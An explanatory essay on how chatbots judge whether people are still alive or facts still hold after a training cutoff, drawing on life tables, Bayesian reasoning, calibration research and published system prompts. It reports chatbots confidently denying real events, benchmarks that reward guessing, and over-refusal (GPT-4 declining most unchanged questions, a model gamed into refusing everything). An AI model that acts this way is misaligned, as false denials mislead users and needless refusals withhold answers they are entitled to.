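If a model gives everyone a 99% chance of still being alive 18 months after its cutoff, it is slightly too cautious about 35-year-olds and far too confident about 80-year-olds. Pope Francis was 86 in October 2023, when GPT-4o's knowledge ends. Men of that age have a 16% chance of dying within 18 months, so by May 2025 his age alone was good reason for a model with that cutoff to be unsure that he was still the pope.

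### Illness, war and fame

A life table describes the average person of a given age and sex in one country, but a chatbot often has more information than that about someone. A serious illness raises the risk of death, sometimes steeply in the months after diagnosis and less for people who survive those months. If an illness made death ten times as likely at every moment (an invented figure), the chance that the 35-year-old man had died after 18 months would rise from 0.39% to 3.8%, and the 80-year-old's from 8.5% to 59%. For many cancers, published survival rates by type and stage are better than any such multiplier.

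War adds a risk that depends more on where someone is than on age. If service at the front added two percentage points a year, again an invented figure, the 35-year-old's chance of having died would be about 3.3%. This estimate can be out of date, because the war may have ended, or another may have begun, after the model's training cutoff.

Famous people can have higher or lower death rates than other people of the same age and sex. *Comparison of cancer and all-cause death rates* (Orchard, Driscoll and colleagues, 2024) compares well-known Australians with the general population between 1971 and 2022. The researchers divided the number of deaths in each group of well-known people by the number expected among people of the same age and sex. The ratio was 1.35 for 655 rock and pop musicians, 0.77 for about 10,000 professional footballers and 0.71 for 1,817 cricketers.

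These ratios change with age. Footballers under 40 died at about a third of the expected rate, and those aged 80 and over at 86% of it. The excess deaths among male musicians occurred in their forties, fifties and sixties. In their sixties, 22 died, when about 12 deaths were expected. Applying the ratios for men in their sixties to the American life table gives a 65-year-old musician a 4.5% chance of dying within 18 months and a retired footballer of the same age a 1.7% chance, compared with 2.5% for the average man. The musicians' figure is uncertain because it is based on so few deaths.

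The musicians' ratio may also be too low for the young, because Orchard and colleagues took their list from Wikipedia, and someone who dies at 25 may never become famous enough for a page. A 1988 book on Australian rock was dedicated to 28 dead musicians, and only five of them have a page in the categories the researchers searched. People who die that young may also never become famous enough for anyone to ask a chatbot about them.

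Fame itself may raise the risk of death. Hepp and colleagues compared 648 singers, matching famous ones with less famous ones of the same gender, nationality, ethnicity and genre. The famous singers had a 33% higher risk of death, according to Epocrates' *Fame itself may increase mortality risk among professional singers* (2025), and died about four years earlier on average, according to BMJ Group's *European/US stars seem to die around 4 years earlier*. Still, the effect is small compared with that of age. Raising a 0.39% chance of death by a third gives 0.52%, whereas the 80-year-old man is more than twenty times as likely to have died as the 35-year-old.

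### The question as evidence

People ask "Did X die?" more often when X has died, so the question itself is evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the question = odds before the question × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how likely people are to ask the question if X has died, divided by how likely they are to ask it if X is alive. For an 80-year-old man, the chance that he has died is about 9% before taking the question into account. If the ratio is 20, the odds rise from 9 to 91 to 180 to 91, a chance of about 66%. For a 35-year-old, a starting chance of 0.3% lies between the figures for men and women. With the same ratio, the odds rise from 3 to 997 to 60 to 997, a chance of about 6%.

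The true ratio depends on the wording of the question, the person and how recent the death is. "How old is X?" is a common question about the living, so its ratio is probably close to 1. The ratio for "Did X die?" is likely to be higher for the young, because people idly wonder whether an old film star is still alive but rarely wonder this about a healthy 35-year-old. West and colleagues found that news coverage surges after a death and soon fades. If questions follow the same pattern, the ratio is far above 20 in the first days and much lower a year later. A company that runs a chatbot could measure the ratio by comparing, in its own logs, how often users ask a given question about the living and about the recently dead.

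Death hoaxes lower the ratio because they make people ask the same question about living people. If hoaxes quadrupled the number of such questions about living celebrities, the ratio would drop from 20 to 5. The question would then raise the 80-year-old's figure only from 9% to 33%, and the 35-year-old's from 0.3% to 1.5%. During a hoax about a particular person, the ratio for that person may be close to 1, so the question would provide almost no evidence of death. A surge of questions is no more reliable than a single question if all the users have seen the same post. Multiplying by 20 for each user would push the model's estimate close to 100% even if the person were alive.

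Charlie Kirk was 31 when a gunman killed him. Men of 31 have a 99.7% chance of surviving 18 months, so an estimate from base rates alone would have made it almost certain that he was alive. Such estimates could be perfectly calibrated across all men of 31, but users ask mostly about the few who have been in the news, and a man who has just died is much more likely to be one of them. For the question alone to raise the estimated chance of death to 50%, users would have to be about 300 times as likely to ask it if the man had died. This is conceivable in the first hours after a shooting, but a convincing hoax can cause a similar surge in questions, and a model can tell the two apart only by searching.

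If a model has no record of a person's death, that is also evidence that the person is alive, and the evidence is stronger when the model can recall most deaths of similar people. Suppose a retired chemist last appears in the training data in 2015, aged 80, and the measured cutoff is in 2025. The life table gives a 62% chance that he died in between. If the model can recall 95% of deaths among people as well known as he is, the lack of any record of his death lowers that chance to 8%. If it can recall only half, the chance is still 45%. A developer who counts only the months since the cutoff will therefore underestimate the chance that an obscure person has died.

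### Injuries go stale in days

Injury needs a different model, because an injured person can get better as well as worse. One option is to define a few states and the daily chance of moving from each to the others. Suppose, using invented rates, that each day 5% of people in critical condition die, 15% stabilize and 80% remain critical, and that those who stabilize do not relapse. The chance of still being critical after *n* days is then 0.8ⁿ, and of those who are no longer critical, a quarter have died and three quarters have stabilized.

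| Days since the report | Still critical | Stabilized | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| 7 | 21% | 59% | 20% |
| 14 | 4% | 72% | 24% |

After three days, a report that someone is in critical condition is about as likely to be no longer true as still true. A report that a man is alive reaches the same level of doubt after about eight years if he was 80, and after about 46 years if he was 35. Because injury reports go out of date so much sooner, even a search result from last week may be too old.

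In this example, the same old report can lead to both kinds of error. A chatbot that repeats "critical" after a week will usually describe someone who has stabilized as worse off than they are, which is close to a false-dead error. But in one case in five, it will imply that a dead person is alive. Assuming the most likely state, "stabilized", would be wrong in 41% of cases. Without newer information, the chatbot can safely say only that the person was in critical condition on the day of the report.

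Real rates vary with the injury and change over time. Someone who has survived the first week is usually more likely to survive the next day than someone who came in an hour ago. Many missing people turn up within a day or two, so those still missing after a month are mostly the harder cases, and the chance of news falls with each further day. The rates in the table are constant, so they give the same chance of a change on day 30 as on day one.

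A person's current state also affects the hazard rates for the other states. A healthy man of 35 has a 0.26% chance of dying in the next year. If he is in critical condition, his chance of dying by tomorrow is 5% in this example. Once a chatbot has learned that someone is seriously injured, a life table is of little use, even if the chatbot has learned nothing else.

### Predicting how long a fact stays true

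Life tables cover only deaths, but a chatbot also has to judge whether facts about jobs, teams, marriages and records are still true. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) proposed a general method called fact duration prediction, in which a system predicts how long a statement will stay true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" stays true for four years.

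Zhang and Choi took their test questions from SituatedQA, a set of real search queries with their correct answers at different dates. Of the 322 questions, 157 had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. For training they used 11,708 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and measured each duration from the start of one answer to the start of the next. They also used about 24,000 sentences from CNN and the *Daily Mail* that mention a length of time, such as a footballer's 12-month contract. They trained BERT, an early language model, to fill in the missing duration after each statement and the word "lasting". One version gave a single duration, and another gave a probability for each of 13 lengths, from seconds to centuries. Their best systems came within three years of the true duration for about 65% of the facts that change over time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average.

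They next tested whether these predictions could correct a system's confidence. They used two question-answering systems built on data from 2018: T5, which answers from memory, and DPR, which reads passages from a copy of Wikipedia. A separate program estimated the chance that each answer was right. When graded against the correct answers for 2021 instead of 2018, both systems were right less than half as often, and their confidence matched their accuracy much less well.

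Zhang and Choi measured this mismatch by expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers by confidence and divide them into ten groups of equal size. In each group, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring the sign. The ECE is the average of the ten differences:

ECE = (1/10) × Σ |average confidence in group *i* − accuracy in group *i*|

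The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero when a system's average confidence matches its accuracy in every group of predictions. If a group holds 10% of the predictions, and the system has an average confidence of 90% in that group but gets 60% right, the group adds 0.03 to the ECE.

Zhang and Choi corrected the confidence in each answer by multiplying it by the predicted chance that the fact would last longer than the gap between training and question, which was three years. If a system is 80% confident in an answer, and the fact has a 50% chance of lasting more than three years, the corrected confidence is 40%. The following table compares the results with two alternatives. One lowers every answer's confidence by the same amount. The other sets confidence to zero for exactly the answers that had changed, though no real system could know which ones those were.

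| | T5 (from memory) | DPR (with 2018 Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2018 answers | 36.0% | 37.9% |
| Accuracy, 2021 answers | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| ECE, 2018 answers | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| ECE, 2021 answers, no correction | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| ECE with the same cut for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| ECE with predicted durations | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| ECE with perfect knowledge of the changes | 0.116 | 0.172 |

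Zhang and Choi report a 50 to 60% reduction in expected calibration error (ECE). In their results, predicted durations reduced it by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, and only perfect knowledge of the changes brought the reduction near 60%. Much of the gain came from lowering confidence in all answers. For DPR, applying the same cut in confidence to every answer reduced ECE by 40%, nearly as much as the predictions did.

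The predictions helped less in identifying which answers were wrong. AUROC measures this as the chance that a system is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. It stayed at 0.77 for T5 and rose from 0.63 to 0.65 for DPR. The difference between calibration error and AUROC matters a great deal for deaths. If 1% of a group have died, a model that gives every member a 99% chance of being alive has almost no calibration error, but it can't identify which members have died.

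Zhang and Choi also used the predictions to decide when to look up an answer. T5 answered first, and if the predicted chance that the fact had changed was at least 50%, the system looked up the answer in the 2021 version of Wikipedia. It did so for 46% of the questions and got 20.5% of all questions right, compared with 19.6% when it looked up every answer. The difference is about three questions, so the result is better evidence that selective retrieval saves searches than that it improves accuracy. They also tested GPT-4 without search in May 2023. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

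### Why one number does not fit a life

A single predicted duration can work fairly well for an officeholder. US presidents serve four-year terms, so anyone who knows when a term began also knows when the answer is most likely to change. But Zhang and Choi left out start dates to keep the method simple, and they acknowledge that this causes errors. Their system predicted that the answer to "When did the last volcano erupt in Iceland?" would last ten years. Only three years separated training and question, so the system stayed confident in its answer, "2010". But eight of the ten years had already passed by 2018, and a volcano erupted in March 2021.

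Lives expose this problem more clearly. American men live 75.8 years on average. That is much longer than 18 months, so a method that compares the two would leave the model's confidence unchanged for everyone, including a man of 90. Counting from birth does not solve the problem, because the method would then set the confidence to zero for any man of 76 or over, while a man of 80 has a 91.5% chance of living another 18 months. The right quantity is the chance of reaching a later age for someone who has already reached this one:

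P(alive *m* years later | alive at age *a*) = S(a + m) / S(a)

Here S is measured from birth, and any life table contains its values. The version of Zhang and Choi's system that predicts a probability for each length is closer to this, but it too leaves out the person's age. Its 50% threshold for retrieval would be far too high for deaths. Even with a correct life table, the system would wait about eight years before looking up the man of 80.

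### Newer work on how fast facts change

Research from 2025 and 2026 has improved on parts of this method by covering more kinds of questions and taking more account of context. But none of the studies below tests estimates of the probability that a person has died.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small classifier to judge whether the answer to a question can change. They used 4,757 questions in seven languages. The classifier reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is the best score) of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for the best of 12 language models. It answers only yes or no, so it gives the same answer for a share price as for who is pope, though share prices change far more often.

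Pletenev and colleagues also describe a circular problem. Questions about a dead person have fixed answers, so the classifier can't reliably identify answers that may be out of date without information about whether the person is alive. One of their examples comes from a dataset released in 2020, which gives "United Nations" as the answer to a question about where Karin Stoltenberg's husband works. They corrected this to "He has died." Her husband, the former Norwegian foreign minister Thorvald Stoltenberg, died in 2018, so the answer was already wrong when the dataset came out.

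In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) used 12 classes, from "within an hour" to "never", instead of yes or no to label 4,031 questions. The best of six open models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52% of the questions and was at most one class off for 79%. The labels themselves are uncertain because another language model assigned them. Human annotators agreed with 76% of the labels in a sample of 240 questions.

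In this study, unlike Zhang and Choi's, the rate of change can depend on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change by the hour during the Games but doesn't change between them. Similarly, "Is X alive?" normally belongs in the class "many years", but it belongs in "a few hours" or "a few days" after someone has shot X. Piryani and colleagues asked Gemma to classify such questions in two contexts with different correct classes. It was right 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but it was right in both for only 15% of the questions, compared with the 21% expected if the two results were independent. The model seems to give a question the same class whatever the context, which is a serious weakness when the question is about someone who has just been hurt.

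Other papers fit decay curves to stored facts. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) sorts web queries into five classes and gives each a half-life, so that the chance of change after time Δt is 1 − 2^(−Δt/half-life). *Chronofy* (2026) learns a separate rate for each kind of information. The best rate was zero for stable medical diagnoses and high for political events, and learned rates beat a plain preference for recent documents in every experiment. The gains may not last as models improve. The system in *Caching for the Future* (2026) estimates how soon each stored memory will go out of date. Its benefit shrank with stronger language models and became a loss on fact-consolidation tasks, which test whether a newer fact overrides an older, contradictory one.

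A fixed half-life means a constant hazard rate, which is wrong for human lifespans because it predicts too many early deaths and too few late ones. A man of 35 has an even chance of living another 46 years, but a half-life of 46 years would give him a 2.2% chance of dying within 18 months, more than five times the figure in the life table.

Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, allowed the hazard to rise or fall with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes:

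S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

The parameter τ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant; above 1 it rises as a fact ages, and below 1 it falls. Karhade fitted the curve to 11,157 facts from successive versions of 107 Wikipedia articles and to simulated patient records. In nearly every group κ was below 1, so the longer a fact had lasted, the less likely it was to change. But people become more likely to die as they get older. A system that learned its decay curve from facts in general would instead become more confident that someone is alive the longer they had lived.

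In Karhade's data, it is also hard to tell whether a fact has changed or only the wording. Half of the opening sentences of the Wikipedia articles lasted no more than 43 days, but editors often reword such a sentence when nothing about the subject has changed. Using a single decay rate for everything made retrieval about 18 times worse than ignoring age. Separate rates did only slightly better than ignoring age, with 26.6% of the top ten results current and relevant, compared with 24.8%. That test used artificial data.

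A model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a fact has changed. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, found that language models represent changeable facts differently from fixed ones, and that their confidence differs too. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested whether a model's internal activity also shows that a fact has actually changed since training. Using 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, they trained probes on six models to detect such changes. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95, while methods based on the model's uncertainty scored between 0.49 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. A model can be certain that Thomas Tuchel coaches Paris Saint-Germain because it remembers the fact well, even if he no longer does.

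The researchers also compared pairs of models on the same questions about positions whose holder had changed between the two models' training cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff almost always got the higher probe score. A model can't contain information about a change that happened after its training, so the probe presumably picks up signs that a change was likely, such as a coach's long tenure. A murder leaves no such sign in the training data. Age and illness might be similar signs for other deaths, but the researchers didn't test this.

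A good estimate helps only if the chatbot uses it. *STALE* (2026) tests assistants on 400 scenarios in which a user says something that invalidates an earlier memory without directly contradicting it. Models that recognized a memory as outdated did not always act on the new information, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old information was still true. So a developer who tells a chatbot there is an 8.5% chance that a man has died also has to check whether its answer about him changes.

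## Answering without a search

Some chatbots have no web search, and in others the user has turned it off or the search fails. The model then has only its memory, the user's question and, if the developer supplies it, today's date. Suppose a model's measured cutoff for deaths is June 2026, and in December 2027 a user asks, "I heard that Arthur Penhale died. Is that true?" Penhale is an invented stage actor who was 80 at the cutoff, and the model has no record of his death. It can answer in five ways.

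| Form | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Flat claim | "Arthur Penhale is alive. He is 81." |
| Dated statement | "He was alive in June 2026. I have no information after that." |
| Probability | "There is about a 9% chance that he has died since June 2026." |
| Abstention | "I don't know whether he is alive." |
| Denial | "No, that is a false rumor. There is no record of his death." |

The flat claim that he is alive is the easiest to read and would be right for most people on most days, but it gives the reader no sign that the model's evidence ends in June 2026. Giving his age in the present tense also implies that he is alive.

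A dated statement, such as "he was alive as of June 2026", stays true whatever has happened since, and a reader who saw an obituary yesterday can tell which information is newer. But it leaves open whether he is alive now. A hasty reader may take it for a yes, or take the "was" as a hint that he has died. The date also has to be that of the model's latest evidence about the person, which may be much older than the training cutoff. If a retired chemist last appears in the training data in 2015, the model should say "the last mention I know of is from 2015", because it has no evidence for "alive as of June 2026".

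The 9% figure is wrong here because it is the chance that any man of Penhale's age has died, and it doesn't account for the fact that someone is asking. If people are 20 times as likely to ask this when the person has died, the chance rises to about 66%. But the 20 is a guess, so a number in the answer would sound more exact than it is. "At his age it would not be surprising" tells the reader about as much, and is kinder to a relative.

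Answering only "I don't know" is never false, but it leaves out what the model learned in training. The model would also give this answer about someone absent from its training data.

A denial makes the same claim as the flat answer and also tells the user that their information is false. A better reply combines several of the five: "I can't confirm that. He was alive in June 2026, but I have no information after that, and he would be 81 now. A recent news report would settle it."

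### When a flat claim is justified

A scoring rule can show how confident a model needs to be before it answers flatly. Give it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, meaning the model's confidence must exceed the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 9 points at t = 0.9, and 19 points at t = 0.95.

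Before anyone asks about his death, Penhale has a 91.5% chance of being alive. With a threshold of 0.95, an unqualified "alive" has an expected score of 0.915 − 0.085 × 19, or about −0.7, so the model should not give that answer. For a man of 35, the expected score is about +0.92. The table shows how long after the cutoff an unqualified "alive" remains justified for men of three ages. It uses the American life table and assumes that the model has no other information about the man and would have learned of any death before the cutoff.

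| Age at the cutoff | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 7 years | about 4 years | about 11 months |
| 80 | about 21 months | about 11 months | about 2 months |
| 90 | about 7 months | about 3½ months | about 3 weeks |

These periods apply to questions that don't suggest a death, such as where someone went to school. When a user asks whether Penhale has died, the chance that he is alive falls to about 34%, too low for an unqualified "alive" at any threshold in the table. The 66% chance that he is dead doesn't justify an unqualified "dead" either. Even the 35-year-old man's chance of being alive drops from 99.6% to about 93%, below the 0.95 threshold, when someone asks "Did he die?"

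The two errors can carry different penalties. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, the confidence threshold for answering is c/(1 + c). A developer who considers a false-dead error five times as bad as a false-alive error could deduct 95 points for the first and 19 for the second. The model would need about 99% confidence to call someone dead but only 95% to call them alive. The right ratio depends on who is asking, because a false-dead error about a soldier does more harm if the reader is his mother than if the reader is settling a bet.

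A dated statement such as "He was alive in June 2026" makes a narrower claim than "He is alive". It is neither a correct answer to the question nor an abstention, so it doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The model's confidence in it must still meet the threshold, but usually does so easily because later events can't make the statement false. A model that isn't confident enough to say "He is alive" therefore rarely has to say "I don't know".

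### The case that tests reward guessing

The scoring rule comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask why models answer when they are unsure. The first part of their argument concerns pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't memorized. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has just finished pre-training should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A little-known person's date of death is the same kind of fact.

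Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues also argue that this hasn't happened because of how models are tested. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they looked at, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers compete on these scores and choose the models that do well on them.

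In its summary of the paper, OpenAI compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but it made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer added a point and each error subtracted one, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

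Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, which developers could ignore. Each question would specify how confident a model must be to answer and the penalty for a wrong answer.

One objection is that people like getting answers, so a company whose chatbot often declines to answer may lose users to one whose chatbot guesses, whatever the benchmarks reward. The fall in unanswered questions that NewsGuard found is at least consistent with this, though web search accounts for some of it. A better benchmark would still let buyers see how many wrong answers come with a high answer rate.

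Strict penalties for wrong answers can also reward a model for not answering. With a threshold of 0.95, a model that answers everything and is right 94% of the time scores −0.2 per question, worse than a model that refuses every question. A developer could therefore raise a model's ranking by making it refuse everything, which would make it useless. Reporting accuracy, errors and abstentions separately would expose this. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also express doubt by hedging or leaving out a detail, instead of saying "I don't know".

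The argument explains guessing, but it has a more serious gap for claims about who is alive. A model that names Francis as the current pope learned that answer from thousands of pages that were right when they were written, so it is confident rather than guessing. If it is 99% sure, it passes every threshold up to 0.99. The penalty can improve its behavior only if its confidence falls as its information ages, which requires either an estimate like the one from the life table or separate training. A benchmark with a fixed answer key can make matters worse by rewarding answers that have become false since the key was written.

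### Why denial is the worst choice

A model that denies a reported death usually does so because it has no record of one. Whether that is evidence depends on when the death would have happened. By Bayes' rule, the missing record changes the odds of death by the factor

P(no record | dead) / P(no record | alive)

If a model recalls no report of a person's death, the odds that the person is dead are multiplied by a factor that depends on when the death would have happened. For a death well before the training cutoff, the factor is small if the model recalls most deaths of similar people. For a death after the cutoff, the model would recall no report whether or not the person had died, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. For a death in the last few months before the cutoff, the factor is somewhere in between.

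The user's report is evidence of the death, though it may come from a hoax. Even if such a report is only five times as likely when the person has died as when they haven't, it should outweigh the model's lack of information, which is equally likely in both cases. A model that denies the report gives more weight to its lack of information than to the only recent information it has. Saying "There is no record of his death" makes the error worse, because readers will assume that someone has checked.

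A correct denial also helps the user only a little. If the news about Penhale is a hoax, denying it saves the user only the minute it would take to act on "I can't confirm it, check a recent news report." If the news is true, a denial may persuade the user to distrust accurate reporting. Meta AI made this mistake when it told people who had already seen the news that the shooting of Donald Trump was a "fictional event."

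A model that has learned of false claims about an event can be more likely to deny the event when it really happens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included a line naming Donald Trump as the current president. Willison explains that the model would otherwise have denied this, because its knowledge cutoff combined with its memory that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. Death hoaxes could have the same effect. A model that has read five false reports of an actor's death has good reason to doubt the next one, but the true report, when it eventually comes, will look like the false ones.

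A model has good reason to contradict the user in two situations, both of which depend on information it has about the person. Death is permanent, so if the model has solid evidence that someone died in 2019, it can reject the claim that they gave a speech last week. It can also reject a claim that someone died in 2015 if it has information about work they did in 2020. Tests are needed to show whether models can distinguish these cases from true claims that weren't in their training data.

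### What Anthropic tells Claude

Willison notes that Anthropic is the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products. The prompts show how one developer has tried to put these choices into words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, they apply to the Claude website and mobile apps but not to the API. Companies that use the API to build their own products on Claude have to write their own rules.

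In the September 1, 2026 prompt in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff and tells Claude to answer as a highly informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from today. When asked about current officeholders, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point to web search. Under these instructions, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify without a search, and it says it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer.

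This is good guidance for the question about Penhale. A well-informed person who had been out of contact since June 2026 would say that he was alive when they last heard of him, and would not call the news of his death a rumor. But Anthropic only asks Claude to note that information "may be outdated", and a reader can do more with a date, such as "as of June 2026", than with a general warning.

The rule has changed little in a year. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes versions from October and November 2025. In October, Anthropic wrote that Claude "can't know either way" about events after the cutoff and neither agrees with nor denies claims about them. In November it changed the phrase to "often can't know" and explained that Claude has no way to verify such claims when search is off. The word "often" is an improvement, since a model's training data can run for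 months past its reliable cutoff. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the newest prompt for a more recent model, dated November 9, 2026, which has the same rule as the September prompt, with the cutoff at the end of May.

None of these cutoff passages mentions death or injury. Their standard example of something that may have changed is who holds office, so Claude has to extend the rule to people's lives by itself. Officeholders are the easier case because elections are scheduled, so a model's training data can include the date a term was due to end. It can't include the date of a death or injury that happened after the cutoff.

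Anthropic makes some exceptions to its own rule by giving Claude the answer. In the Haiku 4.5 prompts from late 2025, it tells Claude that Donald Trump is the current president and took office on January 20, 2025, eleven days before the model's reliable cutoff. The version of November 9, 2026 still has this line. The date he took office will stay correct, but the statement that he is the current president will need changing when he leaves office or if he dies (he turned 80 in June 2026).

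The other exception is better worded. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. These events came after Opus 5's cutoff, so Anthropic describes them in the prompt, with dates and a link to its statement. Anthropic tells Claude to confirm them if asked and not to deny the suspension, and adds that the situation may have changed since. The notice was in use by August 9, when Willison (2026) quoted it. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't include it, presumably because that model's knowledge extends to the end of June.

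A developer could do the same for deaths by listing the most famous people who have died since the cutoff. This would have prevented the answers about Pope Francis. But such a list can't include everyone users might ask about, and a model might take a missing name to mean the person is alive. The developer would have to add that the list is incomplete and keep updating it. Anthropic has not done this. Its November 2026 prompt for Haiku 4.5, whose reliable cutoff is January 2025, includes the export controls but not the pope's death.

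Any error in the cutoff date also carries over into the prompts. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as both the end of the training data and the reliable cutoff. That data would include at most a few days of coverage of a death on June 25. Yet the rule against denial covers only claims about events after June, and users rarely mention the date when they ask whether someone has died. The rule would be safer if it applied to every reported death that the model has no record of, unless the model has evidence that the person was alive later or the death would have fallen in a period it knows well.

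Giving a model a cutoff that is too late encourages it to deny events missing from its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 seems to have had the reverse problem. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reported that a built-in prompt gave the model a cutoff of June 2024 and that it declined to state later facts reliably. Another user got it to give news from as late as June 2025 without a search. If both are right, the model's training data could include Francis's death in April 2025, and the model could still decline to confirm it.

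Claude may not always follow these instructions. Willison found that it also receives blocks of text that Anthropic does not publish, apparently including guidelines on web search.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This is close to the scoring rule above, but it has no numbers, so it doesn't set the point at which a model should stop answering confidently. Versions from 2025 list outdated information as one reason to express uncertainty.

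According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". For a model without search, the news that Penhale has died is unsupported, but a model that denies it is treating it as false.

### When to leave the caveat out

A chatbot that adds "but this may have changed" to every sentence about a living person will annoy its users, and they will stop reading the warning. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut unnecessary caveats, citing user feedback. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) warned against "excessive qualifications" in answers where there is no valid opposing view, though the passage concerns contested topics, not stale facts. Anthropic tells Claude to keep caveats brief and to mention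 its cutoff only when relevant.

In its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic also tells Claude to point out "wherever its knowledge could be superseded" and direct the person to web search. Taken literally, this requires a caveat in every answer about a living person, which conflicts with the instruction to mention the cutoff only when relevant. Claude has to decide which instruction applies, and the prompt has no rule for deciding.

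The complaint about caveats is justified when a model gives the same one for everyone. Eighteen months after the cutoff, about one in 256 men who were 35 at the cutoff has died, compared with about one in 12 who were 80. The same warning about both groups doesn't help the reader tell them apart. The warning becomes useful if the model includes it for the 80-year-olds and omits it for most of the 35-year-olds, as the confidence threshold makes it do.

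There are reasons to drop a caveat besides the threshold. If the model has good evidence that someone died before the cutoff, adding that this "may have changed" would be absurd, because no later event can change it. Many questions about living people also don't depend on whether they are still alive. If a user asks which plays Penhale directed, "he directed nine plays" is true whether or not he has since died. Adding "he lives in Cornwall" would make a claim about his current status that the user didn't ask for. In a long conversation about one person, one caveat is usually enough.

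Some caveats should stay even if they are tiresome. A report of an injury or an arrest is out of date within days, so an answer about one from memory should always give the date of its information. So should any answer to a user who mentions an attack, an accident or a rumor of death, however young the person they ask about is. A short phrase such as "as of June 2026" is enough.

The threshold still lets some errors through. Suppose that on the day after Charlie Kirk's murder, someone asked a model whose data predated it how old he was. Nothing in the question suggests a death, and the life table gives no reason to doubt that a man his age is alive. Under every rule in this section, the model could have answered "31" in the present tense without a caveat.

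## Deciding when to search

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes two of the answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, also rejected the premise, adding that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". That was true as of late 2025, but Perplexity used it to support a false denial. Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

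Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model learns nothing after its knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so its knowledge was probably no newer. The Tow Center concluded that the fault was ChatGPT's inconsistency in deciding when to search. It called the failure "a product defect" because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search when a question calls for it.

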